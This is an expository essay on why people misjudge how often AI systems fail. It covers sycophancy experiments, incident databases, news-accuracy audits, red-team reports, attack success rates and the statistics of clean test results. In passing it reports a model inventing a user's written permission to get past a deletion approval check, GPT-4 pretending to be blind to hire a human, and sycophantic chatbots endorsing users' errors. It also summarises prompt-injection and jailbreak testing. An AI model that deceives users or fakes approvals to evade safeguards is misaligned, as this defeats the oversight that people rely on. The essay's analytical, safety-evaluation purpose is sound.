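Sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with its users even when they are wrong, is especially hard to notice because the answer confirms what the user already thinks. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 students to repair two faulty machine-learning programs with the help of two chatbots, one that endorsed the students' misconceptions and one that corrected them. Students achieved on average 49% of the possible improvement in the program's performance with the corrective chatbot and 5% with the sycophantic one. The 5% was not distinguishable from no improvement.

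The students nevertheless rated the two chatbots about equally helpful and reliable. When asked how the chatbots differed, 12 said they had noticed no difference, five mentioned something unrelated, such as formatting or tone, and seven described the sycophancy. Some students blamed themselves. One thought the work with the sycophantic chatbot had gone badly because the student's own questions were uninformed, and a user who thinks this way will not remember the episode as a failure of the AI.

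The students sensed part of the problem, since they reported less improvement with the sycophantic chatbot and thought it offered fewer alternative ideas. The experiment had only 24 participants, so it could also have missed modest differences in the ratings. Bo and colleagues did not ask how often either chatbot had been wrong, so the link to estimated failure rates is an inference.

Even when a model disagrees, the user may not realise it. In *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), people rated the accuracy of false statements before and after reading a model's response to them. Most forms of disagreement did not reliably convey that the statement was false. The patterns studied included indirect wording and a mixture of agreement and correction.

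### Estimates compared with measured accuracy

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared people's estimates of model accuracy with measured accuracy. Participants read a model's answer with its explanation and gave the probability that the answer was correct. They tended to overestimate this probability and were poor at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Given one of each, they would have assigned the correct answer a higher probability about 59% or 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 75% to 78% for the models' own internal probabilities. Longer explanations raised participants' confidence but didn't help them tell which answers were correct.

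The models that Steyvers and colleagues tested are now old, and the choice of questions probably enlarged participants' overestimate of the models' accuracy. The study included many questions that the models answered with low confidence, and the models got only 50% to 63% of the questions in the final sets right. Participants who expected ordinary performance would therefore have guessed too high. When Dreyfuss and Raux used an ordinary mathematics test, people's average estimate of ChatGPT's accuracy was almost exactly right.

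More recently, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of learning the right answers in two experiments, reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Students answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5, which was told to argue for a particular answer. Depending on the student, it argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student. Students were told the correct answer after each conversation in one experiment but not in the other. At the end, they rated from 1 to 7 how often the assistant had been wrong.

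| Assistant's record in the first four conversations | Rated wrongness, answers revealed | Rated wrongness, answers not revealed | Persuaded in the fifth, answers revealed | Persuaded in the fifth, answers not revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 3.0 | 3.0 | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 4.6 | 4.0 | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 5.6 | 4.0 | 61% | 89% |

Without the answers, students could not distinguish an assistant that was always wrong from one that was wrong half the time. They judged that both were wrong more often than the reliable assistant, but this did not affect which assistant they believed in the fifth conversation.

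Students had felt unsure about that last question, which made them easy to persuade. Jones and colleagues therefore ran another experiment with 420 students, in which the assistant argued against a correct answer that the student had given with high confidence. When students had seen the correct answers along the way, 21% abandoned their answer if the assistant had previously been wrong, compared with 67% if it had previously been right. Without the answers, the figures were 48% and 38%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

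An assistant told to argue for falsehoods is unlike an ordinary chatbot, and a rating of 4 out of 7 cannot be converted into a percentage. Still, the ratings suggest that people with little information give middling answers, as Papenmeier and colleagues found when participants estimated a flawless classifier's accuracy at 82%. Such answers overrate bad systems and underrate good ones. If a system is right 99% of the time, a user can underestimate its failure rate by at most one percentage point but can overestimate it by far more.

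### Which way the error goes

Researchers do not appear to have tested the description–experience gap directly on AI failure rates, and the evidence for the other conditions is uneven.

| Condition | Likely error in the estimated failure rate | Support for AI specifically |
|---|---|---|
| The failure is vivid or strange | Too high | Moderate. Strange mistakes by a parenting chatbot lowered estimates of its accuracy more than reasonable ones, but inferences about ability could explain this. |
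| People learn of failures from a description | Too high | Indirect. The evidence comes from choices between gambles. |
| The failure is recent | Too high for those who just met one, too low for most others | Weak. A severe final mistake lowered trust in an image classifier, but a minor one did not. |
| The failure is easy to recognise | Too high | Moderate. People put a 73% accurate text classifier at 66%, partly because they also rejected correct labels. |
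| Failures are rare | Too low for most, too high for a few | Strong as arithmetic, but untested as a description of users' beliefs. |
| The failure goes unnoticed | Too low | Fairly strong. Warren and colleagues found that people barely distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and Jones and colleagues found that ratings miss large differences in accuracy. |
| People learn only from their own use | Too low for most | Indirect for the gap itself. Jones and colleagues showed that experience teaches little when nobody reveals the right answers. |

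Several of these conditions can apply at once, and their effects may cancel out. In the earlier recall example, a user remembered a failure ten times as readily as a success, so a failure rate of 1% looked like 9%. Suppose the same user notices only one failure in ten and counts the rest as successes. In 10,000 uses with 100 failures, the user notices 10 failures and later recalls 5 of them, along with about 500 apparent successes. The remembered failure rate is then about 1%, which matches the true rate only because the two errors offset each other.

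Rare failures make up too large a share of what a user remembers if the fraction noticed, multiplied by their advantage in recall, is more than one, and too small a share if it is less. The same user could therefore overestimate how often a chatbot produces gibberish, which is easy to notice, and underestimate how often it invents a plausible fact.

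## News coverage, shared examples and incident databases

People also hear about AI failures that happened to someone else. A user posts a screenshot, a journalist writes about it, and the story may end up in a public database of AI incidents. Only some failures make it through each step, and nobody counts the uses in which nothing went wrong. The public therefore can't use these reports to work out how often AI systems fail, and the failures reported are not typical.

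### From one failure to a public belief

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* sets out six filters between a harm and a database entry. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise it as an AI failure, and create a record of it that survives. The record must then reach a person who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the report must fit the database's definition of an incident.

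Most plausible errors never reach the news or a database because users don't notice them. Among the errors that users do notice, they are more likely to share a screenshot of an absurd reply than of a slightly wrong date. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) points out that journalists then favour surprising or controversial incidents. A shocking chatbot reply in the United States that goes viral and forces the company to comment is likely to reach an incident database. A credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country probably won't, because the harm is spread thinly across many people and no single victim can afford to pursue a case.

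Modest differences at each filter multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that a shocking failure has a 50% chance of passing each of the six filters and a dull one has a 25% chance. If the filters are independent, one in 64 shocking failures reaches the database, compared with one in 4,096 dull ones. A shocking failure is twice as likely to pass any one filter, but 64 times as likely to pass all six. Real filters are unlikely to be independent.

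Publicity can also lead to more publicity. In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, Kuran and Sunstein (1999) used the term "availability cascade" for a process in which people voice a belief, others then recall it more easily and find it more plausible, and more people voice it as a result. They wrote that some people join in because they take others' apparent beliefs as evidence, and some because they want to stay socially acceptable. Activists may try to start a cascade.

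Kuran and Sunstein wrote about risks from production, consumption and the environment, but the process could easily apply to AI. An editor who sees three stories about chatbots inventing court cases may conclude that the problem is common and ask for another. A lawyer who has found a chatbot reliable may keep quiet to avoid looking naive. Success stories could spread in the same way and make people underestimate how often AI fails. To show that a cascade had changed beliefs about AI, researchers would need to track coverage, beliefs and the true failure rate over time.

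### Blaming other AI systems

A story about one system can also affect what people expect of others. Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023), in *Algorithmic Transference*, ran 13 preregistered studies (with methods fixed in advance) on 3,724 participants, who learned about failures in public services such as the allocation of benefits. Participants generalised an AI system's failure to other AI systems more broadly than they generalised a person's failure to other people. Longoni and colleagues' explanation is that people tend to see members of a group they don't belong to as much alike, and seem to see AI systems that way too.

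Some generalising from one chatbot to another is reasonable, since many share training methods and some products run on the same underlying model, but it misleads people when systems differ widely. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC found significant sourcing problems in 72% of answers from Google's Gemini, but in fewer than 25% of answers from each of the three other assistants. A reader who knew only about Gemini would have greatly overestimated the rate for the others.

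The 13 studies come from a single team, so independent replications would be valuable. The diagram experiment by Anthis and colleagues offers some indirect support. One tool's failures on easy tasks lowered participants' expectations of AI in general more than its failures on hard tasks did, but the experiment had no human comparison. As with algorithm aversion, a stronger reaction to AI does not prove that anyone misjudged a failure rate.

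### What incident databases count

The AI Incident Database depends on contributors, most of whom submit news articles they happen to have read. Human editors check the submissions. According to the framework, the database held 1,460 incidents in 2026, and 123 named contributors had sent 84% of its 5,866 submissions. One prolific contributor told Richards and colleagues that they stopped looking for articles about an incident when new ones added nothing interesting or they ran out of time. The number of articles attached to an incident is therefore a poor measure of how much attention it received.

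The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, automatically collects AI incidents from the news. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort about 1,000 AI-related events a day into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to harm) and unrelated news. The OECD gives two figures for the number of incidents and hazards that remain, about 10 a day and about 30 a day. The monitor adds articles to an event for four days, and later coverage may appear as a separate event. The OECD acknowledges that its entries are probably only a subset of all incidents.

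The framework's researchers searched the two databases for cases in which chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. For 2025, they found 12 matching entries in the AI Incident Database and 77 in the OECD monitor. When they removed duplicates and general stories from the 77, only three individual cases remained.

Neither the number of database entries nor the number of harmful conversations tracks the failure rate. Entries in the AI Incident Database rose sixfold, from two in 2024 to 12 in 2025, while the researchers estimated that harmful conversations rose only from 2.4 million to 4 million. The total number of conversations about suicide or self-harm tripled, so the share that went badly fell from 60% to 33%.

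The percentages are probably too high, because the researchers took their error rates from tests that OpenAI had deliberately filled with hard cases. OpenAI warns that those rates do not represent average production traffic. The downward trend is more credible than the percentages themselves if the tests overstate failures by a similar factor in both years.

Self-driving cars provide a clearer example, because US law requires companies to report certain crashes. Reports rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, but the framework's researchers estimate that reports per million miles fell from 9.4 to 5.4. The mileage is partly extrapolated, but it grew so much that a moderate error would not change the finding that the rate fell.

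Comparisons between companies or countries have the same problem. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, links more of them to OpenAI than to any company registered with the US securities regulator except Alphabet, Google's parent. But OpenAI also has one of the largest user bases in AI, and according to the study, media-based databases overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. In another database, AIAAIC, 46.9% of incidents came from the United States and 5.9% from China, according to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025). Those shares depend on where journalists and contributors look for incidents as well as on where AI fails.

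Changes over time are also hard to interpret. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts coverage into 14 themes and finds that some take up a growing share while others fade or come and go. A theme's share can fall because another theme attracts more stories. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), public interest in AI brings more reports to the AI Incident Database, but individual failures attract less coverage as AI becomes routine. The paper suggests that growing underreporting is much the larger effect, in which case the count could fall while failures rise.

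Some researchers try to correct incident counts for publicity and for how much a technology is used. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) uses Google search trends to separate real changes in risk from bursts of publicity, and divides the number of incidents by a rough measure of use. That measure is miles driven in California for self-driving cars, and for deepfakes it is based on how many people have starred the main open-source tools on GitHub, which is a much weaker guide to use.

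Aviation has dealt with this problem for decades. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others can report problems voluntarily and confidentially to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. The US Federal Aviation Administration grants limited immunity to people who file reports and uses the reports to find weaknesses in aviation. According to Business Jet Traveler's *Nothing Mysterious About This Drone Report*, NASA warns that it is difficult to infer how common a problem is from voluntary reports, partly because not everyone in aviation knows about the system. AI incident databases deserve at least as much caution, since they depend on news coverage rather than on reports from trained professionals.

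Kuran and Sunstein wanted governments to create an accessible scientific database of risks so that people would rely less on popular misperceptions. A database built from news stories cannot reduce that reliance on its own, because it reflects journalists' choices about what to report.

### Figures that have a denominator

Companies can count what users do across all their traffic. Besides its estimates for psychosis and emotional attachment, OpenAI reported in October 2025 that about 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users had conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* converted the percentages into numbers of people, based on ChatGPT's more than 800 million weekly users. This gave 1.2 million people a week for the suicide figure and 560,000 for the 0.07% with possible signs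 of psychosis or mania. These totals are useful to a crisis service planning for demand, but judging how typical such conversations are requires the percentages.

Both figures describe users, so neither is a failure rate. OpenAI estimated that its updates had cut unsatisfactory replies about suicide and self-harm by 65%, but it did not publish the share of such replies in production traffic. A 65% cut could mean a fall from 10% to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%. On more than 1,000 hard test conversations, the new model met OpenAI's standards 91% of the time. Multiplying the remaining 9% by 1.2 million users would produce an alarming but invalid estimate.

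Audits measure failures by putting a chosen set of questions to several chatbots and judging every answer. In February 2025 the BBC gave four assistants access to its website, asked them about the news and told them to use BBC articles where possible (Owen, 2025, Nieman Lab). BBC journalists found significant issues in 51% of the answers and at least some issues in about nine in ten, according to *Most generative AI responses based on news content contain inaccuracies* (Tobitt, 2025).

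The EBU and BBC study followed in October. Broadcasters from 22 organizations in 18 countries checked about 3,000 answers and found significant issues in 45% of them. ASIS International noted that the figure for questions about BBC news had fallen from 51% to 37%. Nine months after the study, when AI companies had already released newer models, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) repeated the 45% figure.

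Later audits concentrated on elections. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) covered a study by the company Forum AI, and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) published its own audit, *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026). The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG) commissioned the largest audit. Gardner (2026) reported in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that IFPG's researchers had analysed 151,872 answers from seven AI platforms by late October 2026. McQue (2026) reported the error rates for October's answers on how to vote in NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*.

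| Audit | Questions | Failure rate, broad definition | Failure rate, narrower definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBC, February 2025 | News, using BBC articles | About 90% had some issue | 51% had a significant issue |
| EBU and BBC, October 2025 | News, in 14 languages | 81% had some issue | 45% had a significant issue |
| Forum AI, May 2026 | Elections | 90% failed on accuracy, bias or sources | 36% had a factual error |
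| ISD, September 2026 | Voting, in English | 29% were incomplete, inaccurate or outdated | 12% could meaningfully mislead |
| IFPG, October 2026 | How to vote | 13.9% were inaccurate or outdated | 5.9% could mislead a voter |

In every audit, the broad definition gives a rate 1.8 to 2.5 times as high as the narrower one for the same answers, and journalists can choose which rate to put first. Nix (2026) wrote in *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* that nearly a third of answers were incomplete or outdated, apparently referring to the ISD audit, which found 12% of answers potentially misleading. Wilkins (2026) covered another review, of 3,000 AI-generated voter guides, in *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit*, and led with error rates "as high as 48 percent". A maximum helps someone decide which chatbot to avoid, but it overstates the average.

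An audit's failure rate applies to the questions its auditors chose. In the Forum AI study, chatbots made factual errors on 26% of questions about lasting topics and 44% of those about breaking news, according to Statement's *The Chatbots Reply to Their Critics*. At those rates, users who split their questions evenly between the two would get errors 35% of the time, and those who asked about breaking news in one question out of ten would get them about 28% of the time. These rates don't cover recipes, code or most other things people ask chatbots about.

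The way auditors access a chatbot can also affect the error rate they measure. In IFPG's audit, Claude's answers about voting were wrong or outdated one time in three, compared with one time in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic, which makes Claude, told NPR that some safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. IFPG replied that it got comparable results through the ordinary website.

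Other questions can give much more favourable results. NPR and the ratings company NewsGuard tested chatbots on false stories spread by foreign governments. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reported that the chatbots mostly rejected the stories and did better than conventional search engines. This comparison is useful because people who stop using a chatbot will look for answers elsewhere, and search engines also fail.

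Even a low rate of potentially misleading answers can affect many people. If a million voters each asked one question like IFPG's and the answers were like those in the audit, about 59,000 voters would get one that could mislead them, for example about a deadline.

### Why publicised incidents are still useful

One incident proves that a failure is possible, sometimes one that no test had looked for, even if it doesn't show how often the failure happens. News stories from 2024 onwards described people who died by suicide after confiding in chatbots, often over thousands of messages. A test with one question and one answer cannot detect a problem that develops over a conversation that long.

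In October 2025 OpenAI reported testing its models on long conversations based on real-world scenarios. It also added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests. OpenAI did not say that news coverage had prompted these changes, so the connection is an inference from the timing. But a developer that ignored incidents until it could reliably estimate how often they occurred would have learned about such failures later. Kuran and Sunstein accepted that campaigns to publicise a risk can benefit society.

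Incident reports capture sudden harms better than gradual ones. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that growing dependence on a chatbot, subtle persuasion and long-term emotional harm rarely produce a single reportable event. In OpenAI's estimates, signs of heightened emotional attachment were as common among weekly users as explicit signs of suicidal planning, but attachment is much less likely to lead to a lawsuit or a headline.

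## What red-team reports say about how often a model fails

Red teams try to make a model fail, usually before its release, and developers then publish some of what the testers found. Readers can mistake the collection of examples in these reports for evidence of how often the model fails. They can also misread the attack success rate this way, though it is the share of red-team attempts that a judge counted as producing a failure.

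### Why the examples are failures

Red-team reports select for failures because testers are trying to find them. If testers try 2,000 prompts, get 20 failures and describe the five worst, every example in the report is a failure, and the report would look the same if 1,000 of the prompts had failed.

Microsoft's AI red team had tested more than 100 products by October 2024. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) presents five case studies from that work. Each lists the system, the kind of user the testers imitated, the steps they took, the weakness behind the problem and the harm that could follow, but the template has no entry for the number of attempts. In one case the model "usually refused" a request made in one form and "often complied" with it in another, with no figures for either. In another, testers checked an image generator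 for gender stereotypes by running each prompt 50 times and labelling the people in the images. Counting the labels would give a rough rate for each prompt, but the case study shows four sample images and no counts.

The omission fits the purpose of the work. Bullwinkel and colleagues stress that red teaming is not safety benchmarking, and they acknowledge that finding a prompt that produces a harmful response does not show how likely that prompt, or a similar one, is to do so again.

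Some newer reports give a rate alongside the example. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a case in which Fable 5.1 needed a user's approval to delete something and supplied a quotation giving permission that the user had never written. Anthropic found the model working around safety checks in ways like this in less than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored. The case came from monitoring the company's own use of the model, not from a red team, but Anthropic still chose which cases to describe. It says that testing turns up many minor incidents and that it tries to report those that shed light on the model's behaviour.

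### Whether readers take the examples as typical

Researchers do not appear to have tested whether people who read red-team reports overestimate failure rates. It is well documented that the reports select failures, and some evidence suggests that people repeat striking examples without their context. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on AI "scheming" (covertly pursuing goals that the developers did not intend) with the attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language, which it criticises for "an excessive reliance on anecdote". One of its examples is a famous story from GPT-4's safety report, in which the model tried to hire a worker through TaskRabbit to solve a test meant to keep out bots, and pretended to be blind. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the web browsing for the model.

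People who know this story may think such deception is common because of it, but that is an assumption. The availability heuristic predicts this effect because the story is much easier to recall than a percentage. But some readers will know that the testers were looking for failures and will discount the example, perhaps too much. Researchers could test the effect by giving everyone the same failure rate, varying only how striking the accompanying examples are, and asking for an estimate of that rate a few weeks later.

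### What an attack success rate estimates

An attack success rate has a denominator, so it looks more like a failure rate than a handful of examples does. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat it as an estimate, in the way that the survival rate in a clinical trial is an estimate of survival among patients in general. They define the quantity behind the estimate by three choices:

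- a goal distribution, D, meaning which harmful requests the attackers make and in what proportions;
- success criteria, s, meaning exactly which responses count as failures;
- conditions, C, meaning the attackers' resources, information and constraints.

In the simplest case, where each request gets one response, the quantity is

α = the probability that a response meets s, for a request drawn from D, under C

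Changing D, s or C changes α even if the model stays the same. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore argue that attack success rates should be compared only if they estimate quantities worth comparing and do so accurately. They found that red-teaming comparisons commonly fail the first requirement, much like comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one.

The choice of requests can inflate a reported failure rate. One study reported success rates above 80% for attacks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in its "Political Activities" category. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten requests in that category and judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's rules in one case, might break them in seven, and clearly would not in two. The study's "Adult Content" category included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. The study counted an answer to this request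 as a successful attack, even though a model that gives one has done nothing wrong.

Even harmful requests in a test don't represent ordinary use. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own set of cyberattack jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's safety rules), compared with 59% for its predecessor. The share not refused fell from 41% to 8.5%, but neither figure is the share of each model's users who receive forbidden help. Other comparisons by OpenAI used "challenging requests" from production traffic and human red teaming, which are difficult by design.

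Test conditions can affect the measured failure rate even more. Anthropic reports tests of prompt injection, in which an outsider tries to make an AI agent obey instructions that did not come from its user. The security company Gray Swan ran an automated attacker against Fable 5.1 in 40 coding scenarios, and 9.26% of its attempts succeeded without Anthropic's extra safeguards. Gray Swan then built a stronger attacker, which succeeded in 56.87% of attempts against the same model in the same scenarios. Anthropic describes these conditions as deliberately permissive, because the attacker trains on the test scenarios and gets 200 attempts at each. Real attackers usually have neither advantage.

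It is unclear which model the 9.26% describes, because a filter for cybersecurity requests passed most of the attacks to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which gave 95% of the valid responses. Fable 5.1 answered 369 requests itself, and none of those attacks succeeded. The 9.26% is a fair figure for the product as tested, since users' requests go through the same filter, but it is very weak evidence about Fable 5.1 on its own.

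Gray Swan also has a fixed set of 1,804 attacks, which it chose because they worked well across several models. According to Anthropic, models that were targets when people wrote the attacks usually do worse on this set than other models, because the attacks often suit their particular weaknesses. Anthropic therefore leaves the earlier targets out of its comparison. Otherwise, a new model could look safer simply because nobody had yet tailored an attack to it.

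### Counting the best of many attempts

Many studies count a request as a success if at least one of K attempts works. An attack with a 1% chance of working per attempt has a 1 − 0.99^50 = 39.5% chance of working at least once in 50 attempts, and a 98% chance in 392. The same formula gives a user's chance of meeting at least one failure.

Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a study that reported an 89% success rate for its new attack method and 31% for an established rival. The study generated 392 responses to each request with the new method and scored the most promising one, but it generated only one response per request with the rival. The rival's lower rate therefore cannot show that it was the weaker method.

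Repetition may also explain much of the success of more elaborate attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues sent Llama 2, an old model, 160 unaltered requests 50 times each. Under one of the model's settings, they got at least one success on 83% of the requests. An earlier study of the same model reported 88% for the best of 17 attack methods, also counting the best of about 50 attempts. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap is only approximate.

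Anthropic publishes both kinds of rate, which makes the difference easy to see. These results are for Fable 5.1 with the extra safeguards on and 200 attempts per scenario.

| Test | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios with at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier attacker | 2.05% | 18 of 40 (45%) |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 12.80% | 36 of 40 (90%) |
| Using a computer's graphical interface | 0.07% (2 of 2,800) | 2 of 14 (14%) |

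A journalist could accurately write that attackers broke 14% of the computer-use scenarios, or that they failed 99.93% of the time.

Readers cannot convert one column into the other. If every attempt in the first row had an independent 2.05% chance of success, 200 attempts would break about 98% of the scenarios, but the attacker broke only 45%. Successes must have clustered in the scenarios where the model was weak. In an extreme case, a model might always fail on one request in 100 and never on the rest. Its failure rate would then be 1% both per attempt and over the best of 50 attempts. If every attempt at every request instead had an independent 1% chance of producing a failure, the best-of-50 rate would be 39.5%.

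A company defending against a criminal who can keep trying should care about the higher, best-of-K rate, because the criminal needs to succeed only once. For an ordinary user who asks a question once, the chance of a failure is closer to the rate per attempt, provided the question resembles those in the test.

### Disagreement about what counts as a success

Researchers often let others decide which responses count as harmful. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming, of which 66 reported attack success rates. Only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the rest took a definition from earlier work or relied on an automated judge's standard.

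Wan and colleagues collected 1,040 responses to attacks on two older models, Llama 2 and Llama 3, and had eight automated judges score all of them to see how much the judge matters. The attack success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the judge and the model. A human annotator put it at 4.2% for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3. All eight judges agreed that 918 of the attacks failed and 10 succeeded, but they split on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 that the annotator counted as successful.

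Two of the judges differed on which model was weaker. One gave Llama 2 the higher failure rate, 4.4% against 1.9%, mainly because that judge missed fake news and fake reviews written by Llama 3. The other gave Llama 3 the higher rate, 7.7% against 3.5%, largely because it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs or other weapons. After adjusting for the number of comparisons, the first judge's difference between the models could be due to chance. The human annotator found little difference between the models.

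Judges sometimes disagree about what counts as harmful. When asked for fake news, Llama 3 produced an absurd story about pirates who demanded a victim's underwear. Two judges flagged it for violence, and two others treated it as parody. The choice of cutoff can also change the result. When one judge rated responses from 1 to 5, the success rate was 4.6% if scores of 3 or more counted as successes, but 1.3% if only 5s did.

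Wan and colleagues caution that the human labels came from one person, and the experiment used a single set of English requests. It shows that the choice of judge can change a rate severalfold, but not how large the effect is for current models and judges.

Using the same judge for every model does not solve the problem. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected result of a test with one response per request as

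expected attack success rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where TPR is the share of real failures that the judge catches and FPR is the share of acceptable responses that it wrongly flags. Suppose two models both truly fail half the time. If the judge catches 76% of the first model's failures and wrongly flags 16% of its good responses, the measured rate is 46%. If the figures for the second model are 90% and 30%, its measured rate is 60%. The judge is right 80% of the time on both models, yet the second looks much worse.

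### How much a clean result proves

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that when a red team finds no faults, the risks are not necessarily low, since testers often miss faults, particularly when they have limited access or resources. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much finding no faults should change someone's mind.

Suppose a model produces a certain kind of harmful output either at rate p or at half that rate. Kaur uses a factor of two because a 50% reduction is the improvement that safety reports most often claim. If the model answers n independent prompts, it has a (1 − p)^n chance of producing no failures at the higher rate and a (1 − p/2)^n chance at the lower one. The likelihood ratio, which measures how far the result should shift the odds towards the higher rate, is

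[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^n

AdvBench, a widely used test set, has 520 prompts. A model that fails on 1% of such prompts has about a 0.5% chance of getting through all 520 without a failure, and a model that fails on 0.5% has a 7.4% chance. A result with no failures is almost 14 times as likely from the safer model. Someone who began by thinking the two rates equally likely should, after seeing that result, give the higher rate a probability of about 7%. Kaur measures such changes in bits, where each bit doubles the odds, and this result provides 3.78 bits of evidence for the lower rate.

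If p is 0.1%, the two models have a 59% and a 77% chance of showing no failures. Because both would probably pass, a pass provides only 0.375 bits of evidence and lowers the probability that a model has the higher failure rate from 50% to about 44%.

For exactly one failure in the 520 prompts, the likelihood ratio is

2 × [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^(n − 1)

The formula has a 2 because a prompt is twice as likely to fail at the higher rate. The rest of the formula comes from the 519 prompts that did not fail.

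| Higher of the two possible rates | Evidence from no failures | Evidence from one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.78 bits for the lower rate | 2.77 bits for the lower rate |
| 0.5% | 1.88 bits for the lower rate | 0.88 bits for the lower rate |
| 0.1% | 0.375 bits for the lower rate | 0.625 bits for the higher rate |
| 0.01% | 0.04 bits for the lower rate | 0.96 bits for the higher rate |

At 1%, a single failure favours the safer model, because a model with the higher rate would produce about five failures on average and a model with the lower rate between two and three. Kaur writes that having no failures outweighs having one at this rate. It is stronger evidence, at 3.78 bits against 2.77, but both results favour the safer model.

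Replacing one good answer with a failure always moves the evidence about one bit towards the higher failure rate, but the weight of the other good answers depends on how common failures are. If failures are fairly common, 519 good answers are strong evidence for the lower rate and easily outweigh the one failure. The same answers provide almost no evidence if failures are very rare, so nearly all of it comes from the failure.

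Suppose two hypotheses about a model's failure rate differ by a factor of two. In a test of 520 prompts, one failure and no failures are equally strong evidence, in opposite directions, when the higher rate is about 0.13%. Kaur calls this the crossing rate. It is approximately ln 2 / n, where n is the number of prompts, so it falls to about 0.0007% with 100,000 prompts. Below the crossing rate, seeing one failure should change a person's mind more than seeing none. It can therefore be reasonable to give a rare failure considerable weight, even if it is also the most memorable thing in the report.

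The calculation assumes that the prompts are independent, but test writers often produce many variations on a few templates, and a model that handles one variation well will probably handle the others. Kaur divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, a standard correction from survey statistics, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between results from the same template. With ten prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts count as about 274 independent ones. At a 1% failure rate, a test with no failures would then provide about 2 bits of information instead of 3.78. The correction is approximate, but clustering always makes such a result less informative.

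Attempts in human red teaming are even less independent, because testers learn from each one. In Kaur's analysis, an expert who sends 100 prompts, each based on the response to the last, has run one trial. That trial can still provide strong evidence. If such a campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and only 10% of safe ones, a single failed campaign provides 3.17 bits of evidence that the model is safe. If it would also succeed against 85% of safe models, five failed campaigns together provide only 2.92 bits. These percentages are invented. To estimate real ones, developers would need to run the same campaign on models already known to be safe or unsafe.

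A clean sheet also puts an upper limit on the failure rate, though only for prompts like those in the test.

Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, which is affiliated with a security vendor that could gain from the argument that skilled testing is worth more than large sets of fixed prompts. That is a reason for caution about the paper's assumptions on how often harmful outputs occur and how well a skilled campaign could tell safe models from unsafe ones. The affiliation matters little for the formulas, which are simple and easy to check.

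### Possibility, frequency and the case for red teaming

A failure that testers can reproduce, like a publicised incident, proves that a model can fail in that way but not how often it does. The proof holds no matter how many attempts the testers needed or how unusual the prompt was, provided the failure was real and not a judge's error. Kaur treats possibility and frequency as separate questions. Clean answers, however many, do little to show that a failure is impossible, because a model that fails very rarely will usually pass too.

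Running the same prompt another 50 times would help estimate how often it causes a failure. But a prompt that always causes a failure may be one that no user would ever write, so a developer also needs to know how often similar requests appear in production traffic.

Red teaming is valuable because it finds failures that nobody had thought to count. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that benchmarks measure kinds of harm that people already recognise, while testers can explore what a new ability makes possible and then help design tests for it. Testers can also adapt to a particular product and its users. Microsoft's team imitates attackers and ordinary users, including people in distress. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that harmful content is probably worse when a user gets it by accident than when an attacker works to extract it.

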